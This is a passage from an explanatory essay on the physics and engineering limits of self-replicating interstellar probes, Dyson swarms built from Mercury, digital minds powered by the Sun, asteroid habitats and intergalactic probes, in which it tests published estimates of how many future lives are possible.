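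Chips are harder to make because they need extremely pure materials, many chemicals and very precise tools. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. One of them weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the entire lunar seed, and has over 100,000 parts. Freitas estimated that a robot of a given weight would make electronics about 1,600 times more slowly than ordinary parts. The first version of the seed therefore needed over 700 tonnes of robots just to make chips. A later version reduces this by having half of the chip-making robots spend 267 years building more robots before they switch to electronics.

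A probe could use older, simpler chips, which cruder tools can make, or even vacuum tubes, which are mostly metal and glass. But a modern AI chip has around 10^11 transistors, and that many tubes would weigh 100,000 tonnes even at one gram each. If AI ran the factory, it would depend on the parts that are hardest to make. Slower chips might be enough for a probe with centuries to spare, though nobody has shown how simple they could be.

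### The steps of a mission

Engineers have done some version of most steps, but usually on a tiny scale, with help from Earth, or with equipment made there.

| Step | What engineers have done | What nobody has done |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Sent Voyager 1 out of the Solar System at 17 km/s | Brought a spacecraft to even 0.01c |
| Cruise | Kept Voyager 1 working for more than 45 years | Kept a spacecraft working for centuries |
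| Braking | Slowed probes with rockets and planets' atmospheres | Stopped a craft from 0.01c or more |
| Finding ore | Mapped asteroids and brought back samples of up to about 120 grams | Run a mine on an asteroid |
| Refining | Made oxygen from Martian air | Produced metal from rock in space on an industrial scale |
| Making parts | Printed plastic parts on the International Space Station | Built a whole machine from material found in space |
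| Making chips | Mass-produced them on Earth with a worldwide supply chain | Made them from raw rock in one self-contained factory |
| Launching copies | Launched small craft from the Moon | Built and fuelled a spacecraft away from Earth |

Launching the copies may be the step whose difficulty is most underestimated. In Freitas's design, each new probe needs ten million tonnes of fusion fuel. To collect that much, about 21 balloon factories would have to float in a giant planet's atmosphere for 500 years.

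### Breakthrough Starshot

A probe pushed by lasers would need no fuel for the launch. Breakthrough Starshot, which Yuri Milner announced in 2016, was the best-known attempt to develop this method. Lasers on Earth with a combined power of 100 gigawatts would push a sail four metres wide, attached to a chip-sized spacecraft. The craft would reach 0.2c after ten minutes and fly past Proxima Centauri about 20 years later.

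Milner pledged $100 million, but Philip Lubin, the physicist whose work inspired the plan, estimates that the project spent only about $4.5 million, on some 30 contracts (Scientific American, *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*). The project's executive director told the magazine that the project was on hold. James Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, objects that it has neither failed nor been cancelled. He says it paused in 2024 after its first phase had done its job of looking for problems that would make the mission impossible and checking whether they had credible solutions.

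Both accounts fit the evidence, since the researchers found no fatal flaw but had no money to continue. They combined tens of lasers in the laboratory, far fewer than the mission needs, and assembled sail material in pieces millimetres wide. At the current price of about $100 a watt, the lasers would cost $10 trillion. Kelvin Long, an engineer who worked on the project, says the price must fall to between one and five cents a watt, which would bring the total to between $1 billion and $5 billion. Lubin expects a working starship to take 30 to 50 years of very hard work.

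Starshot's craft could not have copied itself, or even stopped. Larger sails are possible in principle, and Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) mentions worked examples of sails more than 100 metres across that would carry people in future centuries. But the power required grows with the mass. Pushing a 443-tonne seed to 0.1c in a year would take about 60 terawatts of laser light, three times as much power as humanity uses, not counting the sail's mass. To launch its copies the same way, the probe would have to build another laser like this at each star.

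### Gas, dust and cosmic rays

Interstellar space contains thin gas and a little dust, which a fast probe hits at its own cruising speed. In *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) calculated the damage to a gram-sized craft travelling at 0.2c. On the way to Alpha Centauri, heavy atoms in the gas, such as iron, would damage quartz to a depth of about 0.1 millimetres, and graphite much less. Dust would do more damage because each grain vaporises a small crater. These impacts would wear away about half a millimetre of the front surface, or perhaps two millimetres if the amount of material along the route matches the higher estimates.

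These depths are a serious problem for a thin wafer but not for a large probe. At 0.1c each dust grain has a quarter of the energy it has at 0.2c, so by the same calculation dust would erode roughly 0.3 to 1.2 millimetres of the surface over ten light-years. A graphite shield a few centimetres thick would be ample. It would also protect the electronics from gas atoms, which stop within millimetres of the surface.

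Rare large grains are more dangerous. Hoang and colleagues find that a single grain 15 micrometres in radius could destroy a gram-sized craft, though such a collision is practically impossible in their model of dust. They add that the sizes of grains on the way to Alpha Centauri are very uncertain. A large probe could survive a grain of that size, but its front is millions of times larger than the small craft's, so it would hit more of the rare large grains. At 0.1c, a grain a millimetre across would hit with the energy of more than 100 kilograms of TNT.

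Freitas's design has a 50-tonne beryllium shield and equipment for flying a protective cloud ahead of the probe. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight (2020)* suggests a shield of ice that the ship keeps refreezing as it wears away, and warns that no theory yet describes such collisions well. Sending several probes to each star would also help.

Cosmic rays pass through any practical shield, but the total dose is probably tolerable for electronics. On its way to Mars, the Curiosity rover measured radiation at a rate of about 0.18 grays a year (a gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram). Cosmic rays are stronger outside the Sun's protection, but even at five times that rate, a chip would absorb only about 900 grays in a thousand years. Many chips hardened for space can withstand 1,000 grays or more. A trip of ten light years at 0.1c takes a century.

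A single particle can still corrupt a memory or burn out a circuit, and parts also age without radiation. Freitas would protect the instructions by carrying six copies. The computer reads two and checks a third if they differ. In 1980 he expected the six copies to weigh 54 tonnes, but each holds only about a terabyte, which now fits on a memory card. Pumps, motors and reactors are harder to back up, and no one has tested any complex machine for even a century in deep space.

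### Braking

A probe has to stop before it can build a factory, and braking from high speed with an engine takes enormous amounts of fuel, as the rocket equation showed for crewed ships. *Self-replicating probes are imminent (2022)*, an optimistic review of the field, covers two methods that would avoid most of this fuel use: sails that use light and sails that use electric or magnetic fields.

Starlight is too weak to stop a fast probe. Suppose a craft weighs a tenth of a gram per square metre of sail, roughly what Starshot intended, and passes a Sun-like star at an eighth of Mercury's distance from the Sun. Allowing for the star's gravity, the light could stop the craft only if it arrived at about 700 kilometres a second or less. A craft arriving at 0.1c, or 30,000 kilometres a second, would pass so quickly that it slowed by only about nine kilometres a second.

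A magnetic sail, a large loop of superconducting wire, looks more promising. Its magnetic field pushes aside charged particles between the stars, which slows the probe. The force falls with the square of the probe's speed, so the sail becomes much less effective as the probe slows. With one charged particle in every ten cubic centimetres, slowing a 1,000-tonne probe from 0.1c to 0.01c in 50 years would take a field about 1,200 kilometres across. A fusion engine with an exhaust speed of 0.03c could then stop the probe with fuel equal to about 40% of its final mass. No one has flown a magnetic sail, but the method does not require new physics.

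### How fast the probes would spread

Distance limits how quickly self-replicating probes could fill the galaxy more than copying does. The Milky Way has around 10^11 stars, and 37 doublings turn one probe into 2^37, or 1.4 × 10^11. If each doubling took 1,000 years, as in Freitas's design, there would be a probe for every star after 37,000 years. Crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light years at 0.1c would take a million years.

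Long stops can change this, because the probes at the edge of the expansion must build new ones before it can go further. The total time is the travel time plus the number of stops times the length of each stop. With jumps of ten light years, there are 10,000 stops.

| Length of each stop | Time to cross, jumping 10 light years | Time to cross, jumping 100 light years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million years | 1 million years |
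| 100 years | 2 million years | 1.1 million years |
| 1,000 years | 11 million years | 2 million years |
| 10,000 years | 101 million years | 11 million years |

If probes make short jumps and spend 1,000 years building at each stop, they spend ten times as long building as travelling. Longer jumps reduce this delay, and slower waves of probes could reach the stars that the first ones skipped. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes (2012)* assumes a lower speed of 0.01c, which would make travel take ten times as long. As with slow crewed ships, these delays barely affect Newberry's estimate for the Milky Way.

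A bigger threat is that the line of probes could die out. *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (Ashworth, 2022) re-examines recent claims that such machines must fail after a certain number of generations. Occasional failures would not stop the expansion. Freitas suggests that a factory lasting 5,000 years could launch nine probes, so the population would grow if more than one in nine succeeded. Inherited faults are more dangerous because they could affect every descendant, but comparing several copies of the instructions would catch nearly all of them. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) notes that mutant probes that prey on the others would struggle to catch probes with the same top speed.

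### What AI and robots of 2026 change

In 2020 Borgue and Hein named weak AI as one of the main obstacles. They thought running a large factory without help would take something like artificial general intelligence, so people on Earth would have to control parts of their small probe. Remote control is impossible at another star, because a question sent from ten light years away takes 20 years to get an answer.

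AI has advanced a lot since then. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Robots are also improving. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) described a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), the best general-purpose language model tested succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts when controlling a simulated humanoid.

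These results make it much more plausible that software could eventually run a factory by itself. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel (2018)*, the main task of a probe's AI would be to adapt the probe's design to whatever materials it finds in a star system, and AI agents already do some engineering of that general kind. A 4% failure rate is acceptable in a car plant because someone can step in, but a probe would have to notice and repair its own failures for centuries, including those in its repair robots.

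AI could also help engineers design simpler chips, better refineries and factories with fewer kinds of parts. It can't change the energy needed to reach 0.1c, the impact of a dust grain at that speed, or the elements in a particular asteroid. It can't replace every physical test either, since only long experience can show whether a motor lasts 200 years.

### The missing factory on Earth

Digital expansion escapes the biological limits. A machine doesn't need air or time to grow up, can be switched off during the voyage, and can be sent despite a high risk of failure. The strongest objection is that no one has built a self-replicating factory even on Earth, where there is air to cool it, ore of every kind and engineers to fix it. People have discussed detailed designs since 1980, so someone might have built one by now if it were fairly easy.

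The absence of a closed factory on Earth is weaker evidence than it first appears, for two reasons. First, human industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, as Freitas and Zachary point out, so complete closure is clearly possible at some size. Second, companies have little reason to make everything in one place. In 1980 the Japanese firm Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots, with about 100 people supervising. The plant did not need to mine its own metal or make its own chips, because buying them was cheaper.

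But human industry includes billions of people and millions of workplaces, and Freitas and Zachary concede that nobody knows the smallest size at which a machine economy can sustain itself. That size matters more than anything else for interstellar travel. A 443-tonne seed travelling at 0.1c has as much kinetic energy as the world uses in about four months. If the smallest workable seed weighed a million tonnes, its kinetic energy at that speed would equal 750 years of world energy use. A civilisation that captured much of the Sun's light could supply even that much energy, but it would have to build the collectors before the first launch.

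Self-replication is also easier to test than human reproduction in space. Without putting children at risk, engineers could build a factory on the Moon, supply its vitamin parts from Earth, and measure how its closure improved over a few decades.

Within the Solar System, a closed economy could be as large as necessary and trade parts between Earth, the Moon and the asteroids. Newberry's 10^30 digital lives around the Sun therefore depend on much easier engineering than the 10^45 in the Milky Way, which also require a seed compact enough to fit inside a spacecraft, a working brake and machines that survive the trip. These requirements are good reasons for a lower credence in the larger total. But at a credence of 1 in 10^21, the Milky Way's digital minds would still supply Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, and nothing known about the requirements comes close to justifying a credence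 below that.

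## Collectors around the Sun and digital populations

If no ship or probe ever reaches another star, the number of future lives depends on how much of the Sun's power a civilisation can use. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 20 trillion times the power humanity uses, and almost all of it escapes into deep space. Supporting the 10^30 digital lives that Newberry estimates for the Solar System would take only 1% of that power, but it would also require building the collectors and the computers.

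The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed capturing a star's light in 1960. His example was a shell around the Sun, two to three metres thick, made from Jupiter's material. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* puts the energy needed to take Jupiter apart and rearrange it at about 800 years of the Sun's output. Dyson soon clarified that "a solid shell or ring surrounding a star is mechanically impossible" (quoted in Smith 2021, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*). He had in mind a swarm of separate collectors.

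A swarm can start small and grow. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, estimated that humanity had put roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into Earth orbit, enough to block about one part in 10^19 of the Sun's light.

### Dismantling Mercury

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes the best-known construction plan, which is to take Mercury apart and put the collectors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere of that radius, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equal to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Most of the collectors would be lightweight mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells.

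Lifting all of Mercury's material out of its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The whole Sun gives off that much in 80 minutes, but a new mine would have only a tiny fraction of the Sun's power. The plan gets round this with a feedback loop, in which machines use solar power to mine rock and throw it into space, turn it into collectors, and use the extra power to mine more. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

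- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power goes into launching material, probably with electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes into processing rock or is lost.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
- It takes five years to turn rock into working collectors.

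A rough calculation shows why the growth is so fast. One square kilometre of collector at Mercury's distance catches about nine billion watts, of which three billion are usable and 300 million go into launching rock. Each kilogram needs about nine million joules to escape, so the launchers lift 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of that makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors, so the area grows about 670-fold every five years and passes the 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometres of a complete swarm in the sixth cycle. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four years.

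Even with poor efficiency, the swarm could be built within a few centuries. It would take about 83 years if the collector area grew tenfold in each cycle, and about 280 years if the area doubled.

It would be a much bigger problem if the machines couldn't make more of themselves. The calculation covers the mass of the collectors but not the mines, launchers and factories, which would also have to multiply enormously. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can do any task that people can, including building new factories. As with the self-replicating probe, nobody has shown that this is possible, though a factory on Mercury could at least import parts from Earth.

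### Waste heat

In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman examines a serious flaw in the 31-year schedule. Near the end, the collectors would send a large share of the Sun's power to one small planet. If all of the Sun's output turned into heat there, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, but the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 kelvin.

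The builders would have to stop increasing the power about two decades into the project. After that, the pace would depend on how hot Mercury's surface could get, because the heat a surface can radiate rises with the fourth power of its temperature. The table gives the time needed to lift the whole planet at four surface temperatures. The middle column uses the blogger's assumption that half the energy lifts rock. The last column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of a tenth and assumes that the rest becomes heat on the planet.

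| Surface temperature | Time if half the energy lifts rock | Time if a tenth does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 14,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 850 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 53 years | 480 years |

Mercury's rock and iron melt at around 2,000 kelvin, so the top row is the most realistic, and even in that case the electronics would need powerful refrigeration. The original schedule is probably too short by a factor of hundreds or thousands. But 120,000 years is 0.005% of the 2.5 billion years that Newberry allows for a civilisation around the Sun, so the delay has almost no effect on the number of future lives.

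The builders could also avoid much of the heat by making thinner collectors. If 1% of Mercury were enough, they would need only about 1.7% of the energy. At 1,000 kelvin, the job would take about 230 years if half the energy went into lifting rock. The collectors would be as thin as a five-micrometre sheet of iron. This is conceivable, since Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a film about one micrometre thick held up by stiffer struts.

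Pumping the heat into Mercury's interior would not help at full power, because the whole planet would warm by more than one degree a second. Asteroids would be easier to keep cool because they are small and far apart, but the asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass.

### Raw materials and sunlight on Earth

Smith would rather build on Mars than on Mercury. Getting into orbit around Mercury requires a change of speed of 12.58 kilometres a second, compared with 2.83 for Mars, and daytime temperatures on Mercury reach about 450 °C. Most of Mercury's iron is in its core and only 1% of the crust is iron, so the first collectors would have to use other materials, such as aluminium and magnesium.

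Smith's project is far smaller, however. Its 5.5 billion satellites would match the world's 2019 power use, about 18 terawatts, within 50 years. That is one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output, so the study is weak evidence about how hard a full swarm would be. (The abstract also gives an efficiency of 0.74% to 2.77% of the Sun's output, which can't be right for a swarm that supplies 18 terawatts.)

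Collecting the Sun's energy with solar cells would take a great deal of silicon. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) describes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun that would use 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon and turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity. If all of Mercury's rock has the same proportion of silicon as its crust, the planet contains only about a quarter of that amount. Thinner cells would need less silicon, and mirrors with heat engines would need hardly any.

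Peters chose that distance to protect life on Earth. According to Thompson's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a complete sphere of solar cells outside Earth's orbit would send back enough heat to warm the planet by 140 °C. The partial swarm, which would cover 22% of the sphere according to pv magazine, would warm Earth by less than 3 °C. If a complete swarm were built at Mercury's distance, Earth would receive infrared heat instead of sunlight, and plants would die. The builders would have to let some sunlight through or give up on natural life on Earth. Newberry's 1% would leave Earth with nearly all its light.

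### Collisions

A swarm would also need constant steering. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates that if the collectors moved on random orbits, the average time before something hit a given collector would be roughly the orbital period divided by the product of 2π and the share of the Sun's light that the swarm blocks. For a complete swarm at Earth's distance, that is about two months. But fast debris from each collision would destroy other collectors, and this chain reaction would grind the swarm to dust in about two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) also concludes that a complete, unsteered swarm on random orbits would destroy itself immediately.

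The builders would choose orbits that don't cross. Armstrong and Sandberg consider coordination a minor difficulty, because suitable orbits exist and the collectors would have plenty of energy to correct their course. That seems reasonable as long as the control system works. If that system failed, the planets' gravity could make orbits cross within millions of years, and Lacki expects most abandoned swarms to be short-lived in cosmic terms.

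*Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Some reflectors could hold their orbits without active control, and the pressure of sunlight could in principle keep their orbits in parallel planes so they cross less often. This works only for very light reflectors, and Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors are about 2,500 times too heavy for sunlight to balance the Sun's gravity.

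Smaller swarms are safer. If collectors on random orbits at Earth's distance from the Sun blocked 1% of its light, the average time before a collision would be about 16 years, long enough to notice and repair a fault. A digital population that lasted billions of years would still have to keep its swarm in order the whole time, so Newberry's duration assumes reliable maintenance.

### How many minds the Sun could power

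Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed for ordinary computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Dividing the Sun's output by that figure gives 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second.

Wright refines the calculation for machines that both receive and shed energy as radiation, which raises the result at 300 kelvin slightly, to 1.7 × 10^47. In Wright's model, a complete swarm at that temperature would be 1.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. At Mercury's distance, it would reach about 630 kelvin and perform less than half as many erasures, but it would cover only a twentieth of the area. Wright concludes that small, hot swarms generally make the best use of material, though ordinary silicon chips would fail at 630 kelvin.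 Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might do better than Landauer's limit, though correcting errors would still produce heat.

Bostrom estimates 10^42 operations a second for each star, which is far below this limit. That is enough for 10^25 minds, each using 10^17 operations a second. At the Sun's full output, each operation could use about 4 × 10^-16 joules, or 130,000 times the energy of erasing one bit at 300 kelvin. The actual margin is smaller than 130,000 because a useful operation, such as multiplying two numbers, involves many erasures.

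The best AI chips of 2026 perform very roughly 10^13 simple operations per joule when they work at full speed on low-precision numbers. With the Sun's entire output, such chips could perform about 4 × 10^39 operations a second, enough for 4 × 10^22 minds at Bostrom's figure for the computation each mind needs. Supporting Bostrom's 10^25 minds would require chips about 260 times more efficient. Newberry's 10^23 would require an improvement of less than a factor of three, so present-day chips would be almost efficient enough for that estimate if the software for a digital mind existed.

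Nobody knows how much computing a mind needs. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second could match the brain's performance, and unlikely that it would take more than 10^21. Copying a particular brain may take more than matching its abilities. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of the brain's firing neurons would need about 10^18 operations a second, and a detailed model of their electrical behaviour about 10^22. Simulating every molecule in one brain would take about 10^43, which is more than Bostrom's star-powered computer could perform.

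The table shows how much this uncertainty matters. It assumes that the computers use all of the Sun's output and that each life lasts a century. The last column covers Newberry's 2.5 billion years.

| Operations a second per mind | Minds with 2026 chips | Minds with Bostrom's computers | Total lives with 2026 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 4 × 10^24 | 10^27 | 10^32 |
| 10^17 | 4 × 10^22 | 10^25 | 10^30 |
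| 10^18 | 4 × 10^21 | 10^24 | 10^29 |
| 10^22 | 4 × 10^17 | 10^20 | 10^25 |

The totals span seven orders of magnitude, and the smallest exceeds Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24. Low computing efficiency would bring the total below that figure only if simulating a mind required far more detail than the electrical activity of its neurons, or if the computers received much less than the Sun's full output.

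### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to run AI computers in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant and there is no local opposition. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite of about 60 kilograms carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip that uses up to 700 watts. The company used the chip to train a very small language model on Shakespeare and to run one of Google's open models. In May 2025 China launched 12 satellites that process data in orbit, the first of a planned network of thousands.

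Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, with two prototype satellites planned for early 2027. A later version would be a cluster of 81 satellites that fly within about a kilometre of the cluster's centre and exchange data by laser. Google's engineers tested one of their AI chips in a proton beam. Its memory began to show errors at almost three times the radiation dose expected over five years in orbit, and the chip survived about 20 times the expected dose without permanent failure.

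SpaceX has the largest plans. In January 2026 it asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Musk's target is 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite, or ten kilograms per kilowatt. Starcloud's first satellite weighed more than 80 kilograms per kilowatt.

A data centre in space would have to radiate its heat away, because there is no air to cool the chips. A flat radiator at 300 kelvin sheds about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides if neither faces the Sun or Earth. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need about 1.1 square kilometres of radiator and, with typical solar cells, more than three square kilometres of panels. This would be a very large structure; by comparison, the main cooling system of the International Space Station sheds only about 70 kilowatts. But the radiators would be smaller than the solar panels,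 so builders who can manage the panels can probably manage the radiators too.

At the 2018 Falcon 9 price of $2,720 a kilogram, a satellite that met Musk's target would cost about $27,000 per kilowatt to launch. Google's engineers think the price could fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would reduce the launch cost to $2,000 per kilowatt. AI chips themselves cost tens of thousands of dollars per kilowatt, so launching them would then be a small part of the total cost.

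These projects are good evidence that AI chips can work in space, but almost none about industry there, because factories on Earth make every part. Musk has spoken of launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, which would add 100 gigawatts annually at the target weight. At that rate, reaching 1% of the Sun's output would take 38 trillion years. A swarm therefore has to come from mines and factories that multiply in space, which orbital data centres do not test.

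The weight of the hardware also makes construction a tighter limit than computing. At ten kilograms per kilowatt, satellites that used all of the Sun's power would weigh about 11 times as much as Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass would make enough satellites to use about 4% of the Sun's output. With 2026 chips and 10^17 operations a second per mind, that share would support about 1.7 × 10^21 minds at once, or 4 × 10^28 over 2.5 billion years. Lighter satellites or material from other planets would raise this total.

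### Habitats built from asteroids

Living people need much more material than digital minds. In the 1970s, the American physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed housing people in rotating cylinders in space, built with material from the Moon and asteroids. His largest design was 32 kilometres long and 6.4 kilometres wide, with room for millions of people. Shielding alone would limit the number of people the asteroid belt could house to about 2.4 × 10^15, and they would also need food, water and air.

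Mautner (2005), in *Life in the Cosmological Future*, measured the nutrients in meteorites that resemble carbon-rich asteroids and calculated how much living matter they could support. Nitrogen runs out first. Mautner's estimate is 4.8 × 10^15 people if they use only the nitrogen that hot water extracts from the rock and each person needs 1,000 kilograms of plants and other organisms. Extracting all the nitrogen raises the limit to about 6 × 10^17. Leaving out the supporting plants and animals as well gives Mautner's highest figure, 6 × 10^18, but people would then need some other way to make food and recycle waste.

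These figures assume 10^22 kilograms of suitable asteroids, about four times the estimated mass of the asteroid belt. Scaling them down to the belt's estimated mass gives 1.1 × 10^15 people with simple extraction and 1.4 × 10^17 with complete extraction. The lower figure is close to the shielding limit, although the two calculations have almost nothing in common.

Mautner also counts only the nitrogen in living things, about 17 kilograms per person, and leaves out the air. If ten million people shared one of O'Neill's largest cylinders and breathed ordinary air at sea-level pressure, the air would contain about 90 tonnes of nitrogen per person. Even if all its nitrogen were extracted, the belt could then support only about 3 × 10^13 people. It could support many more if the habitats were smaller, or if the air were thinner and had more oxygen.

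Waste becomes even more important over long periods. Mautner considers a population of 6 × 10^18 that loses 0.01% of its living matter each year, for example through leaks, and never replaces it. The last person would die after about 430,000 years. The total would be about 6 × 10^20 lives of a century each, and spreading the same material over a longer period wouldn't increase it. To last for billions of years, habitats would have to lose less than about one part in a billion a year or recover what they lost.

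Asteroids alone fall short of supporting Newberry's 2 × 10^19 people by a factor of roughly 10,000, but comets could supply much more. Mautner estimates their mass at 10^24 kilograms in the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, and 10^26 kilograms in the much more distant Oort cloud. Even simple extraction from the Oort cloud would provide nutrients for more than Newberry's population. A solar sail at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light would take over 6,000 years to get there, which is possible for a civilisation that has billions of years.

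### The total if nothing leaves the Solar System

If settlement is confined to the Solar System, Newberry's two Milky Way rows, with 10^36 biological and 10^45 digital lives, no longer apply. The largest remaining total is 10^30 digital lives, a million times Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24. Bostrom's more efficient computers would raise that total to about 2 × 10^32 if they used all of the Sun's power. Satellites built from half of Mercury, with 2026 chips and the weights Musk hopes for, would support 4 × 10^28 lives. Assigning that future a probability of one in 40,000 would be enough to give 10^24 expected lives.

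Without digital minds, the number of possible lives depends much more on the supply of material. Newberry's 10^27 biological lives would require comets or dismantled planets, because asteroids alone would support at most about 10^23.

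## Expansion to other galaxies

Newberry's largest totals, 10^45 biological lives and 10^54 digital ones, assume settlers spread far beyond the Milky Way. Groups of galaxies lie millions of light years apart, so the settlers would almost certainly have to be machines. The second half of Armstrong and Sandberg's paper gives the best-known argument that machines could make the trip. It starts with a finished swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

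### A probe for every galaxy

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes would fly directly to each reachable galaxy instead of hopping from one to the next. Each probe would carry a 30-gram self-replicating machine (a replicator), which would land on an asteroid and then settle the rest of the galaxy. The launcher stays behind, so a probe needs fuel only to brake, but that fuel makes up nearly all of its mass. The table shows their four designs. The last column is based on a swarm that turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and a launcher that wastes half of that power.

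| Braking method | Launch speed | Mass at launch | Energy per probe | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 5 × 10^20 J | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 9 × 10^20 J | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99c | 5 kg | 3 × 10^18 J | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| None | 0.99c | 1 kg | 5 × 10^17 J | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

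The title of *Eternity in six hours* comes from its fusion design. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.52 billion probes. Each probe needs 9 × 10^20 joules, about 18 months of the world's energy use, for a total of 1.4 × 10^30 joules. The launcher delivers 3.8 × 10^26 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 6.3 × 10^25 watts, so it could supply that energy in about 21,600 seconds, or six hours. Launching every probe in that time would mean 70,000 launches a second, but the launches could be spread over a century, using less than a thousandth of a percent of the swarm's power.

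The design without a rocket relies on cosmic expansion, which gradually slows anything coasting between galaxies. A probe sent far enough would have little speed left when it arrived, though the trip might take tens of billions of years.

### Which assumptions matter most

The 30-gram replicator seems the most speculative assumption. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that people can eventually copy anything nature does, and that a one-gram acorn already grows into an oak tree that makes more acorns. But an acorn grows in suitable soil and air, and nobody knows how to build a similar machine that works on an asteroid. They therefore repeat the calculation with a 500-tonne replicator, close to the mass of Freitas's 443-tonne seed. The fusion launches then take 11,400 years instead of six hours, still a very short time compared with the billions of years the galaxies will last.

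The engine matters far more, because the mass of fuel grows exponentially as the exhaust gets slower. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a fusion exhaust of 0.084c. With the 0.03c exhaust used above for a crewed ship, a probe braking from 0.8c would weigh 240 billion tonnes at launch. All the probes together would outweigh Mercury, and launching them would take 11 million years of the swarm's output. A civilisation with that engine would do better to launch at 0.5c. Each probe would then weigh about 2,700 tonnes, and the launches would take 38 hours of the swarm's output. At that speed, the civilisation could reach 116 million galaxies instead of 762 million.

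Dust has a similar exponential effect. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is e^(d × A × ρ), where d is the distance, A is the probe's frontal area and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the fastest probes on the longest trips, the exponent is about 3.4, so roughly one in 31 survives, and Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending 40. With ten times as much dust, the exponent would be 34 and only one probe in 700 trillion would survive. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design.

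They also assume that every probe has a frontal area of one square centimetre, which is reasonable for a probe weighing a few kilograms but not for the 15-tonne fusion probe. At the density of water, that probe would have to be a needle 150 kilometres long. With a frontal area of one square metre, it would hit 10,000 times as many grains. To have the same odds of surviving the trip, it would have to withstand impacts equal to about 12 tonnes of TNT, instead of the grenade-sized blasts they allow for. The fusion design therefore needs a substantial shield, which they left out.

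They also say little about the launcher. To reach 0.8c, a magnetic gun that accelerated probes at 10,000 times Earth's gravity would need a barrel about 600 million kilometres long, four times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Lasers, which Armstrong and Sandberg mention as an alternative, would not need a barrel.

These problems make "six hours" a poor guide to how hard intergalactic travel is. The hard part is building a probe that still works after millions or billions of years. None of the problems shows that such travel is impossible.

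### Galaxies that are already out of reach

Even a perfect probe could reach only a small part of the universe, because space is expanding. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its near neighbours together, but more distant galaxies are moving away, and the expansion is speeding up. In the standard model of cosmology, distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years.

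Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out what this means for travel. Let a(t) be the size of the universe at time t compared with its size today. The furthest light can get, measured in today's distances, is

reach = ∫ c dt ÷ a(t), from now to the infinite future.

Once distances double every 12 billion years, the distance light covers in each such period, measured at today's scale, is half what it covered in the one before. The total distance is therefore finite, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light years. *Cosmological horizons* (2025) gives almost the same figure, 16.59 ± 0.18 billion.

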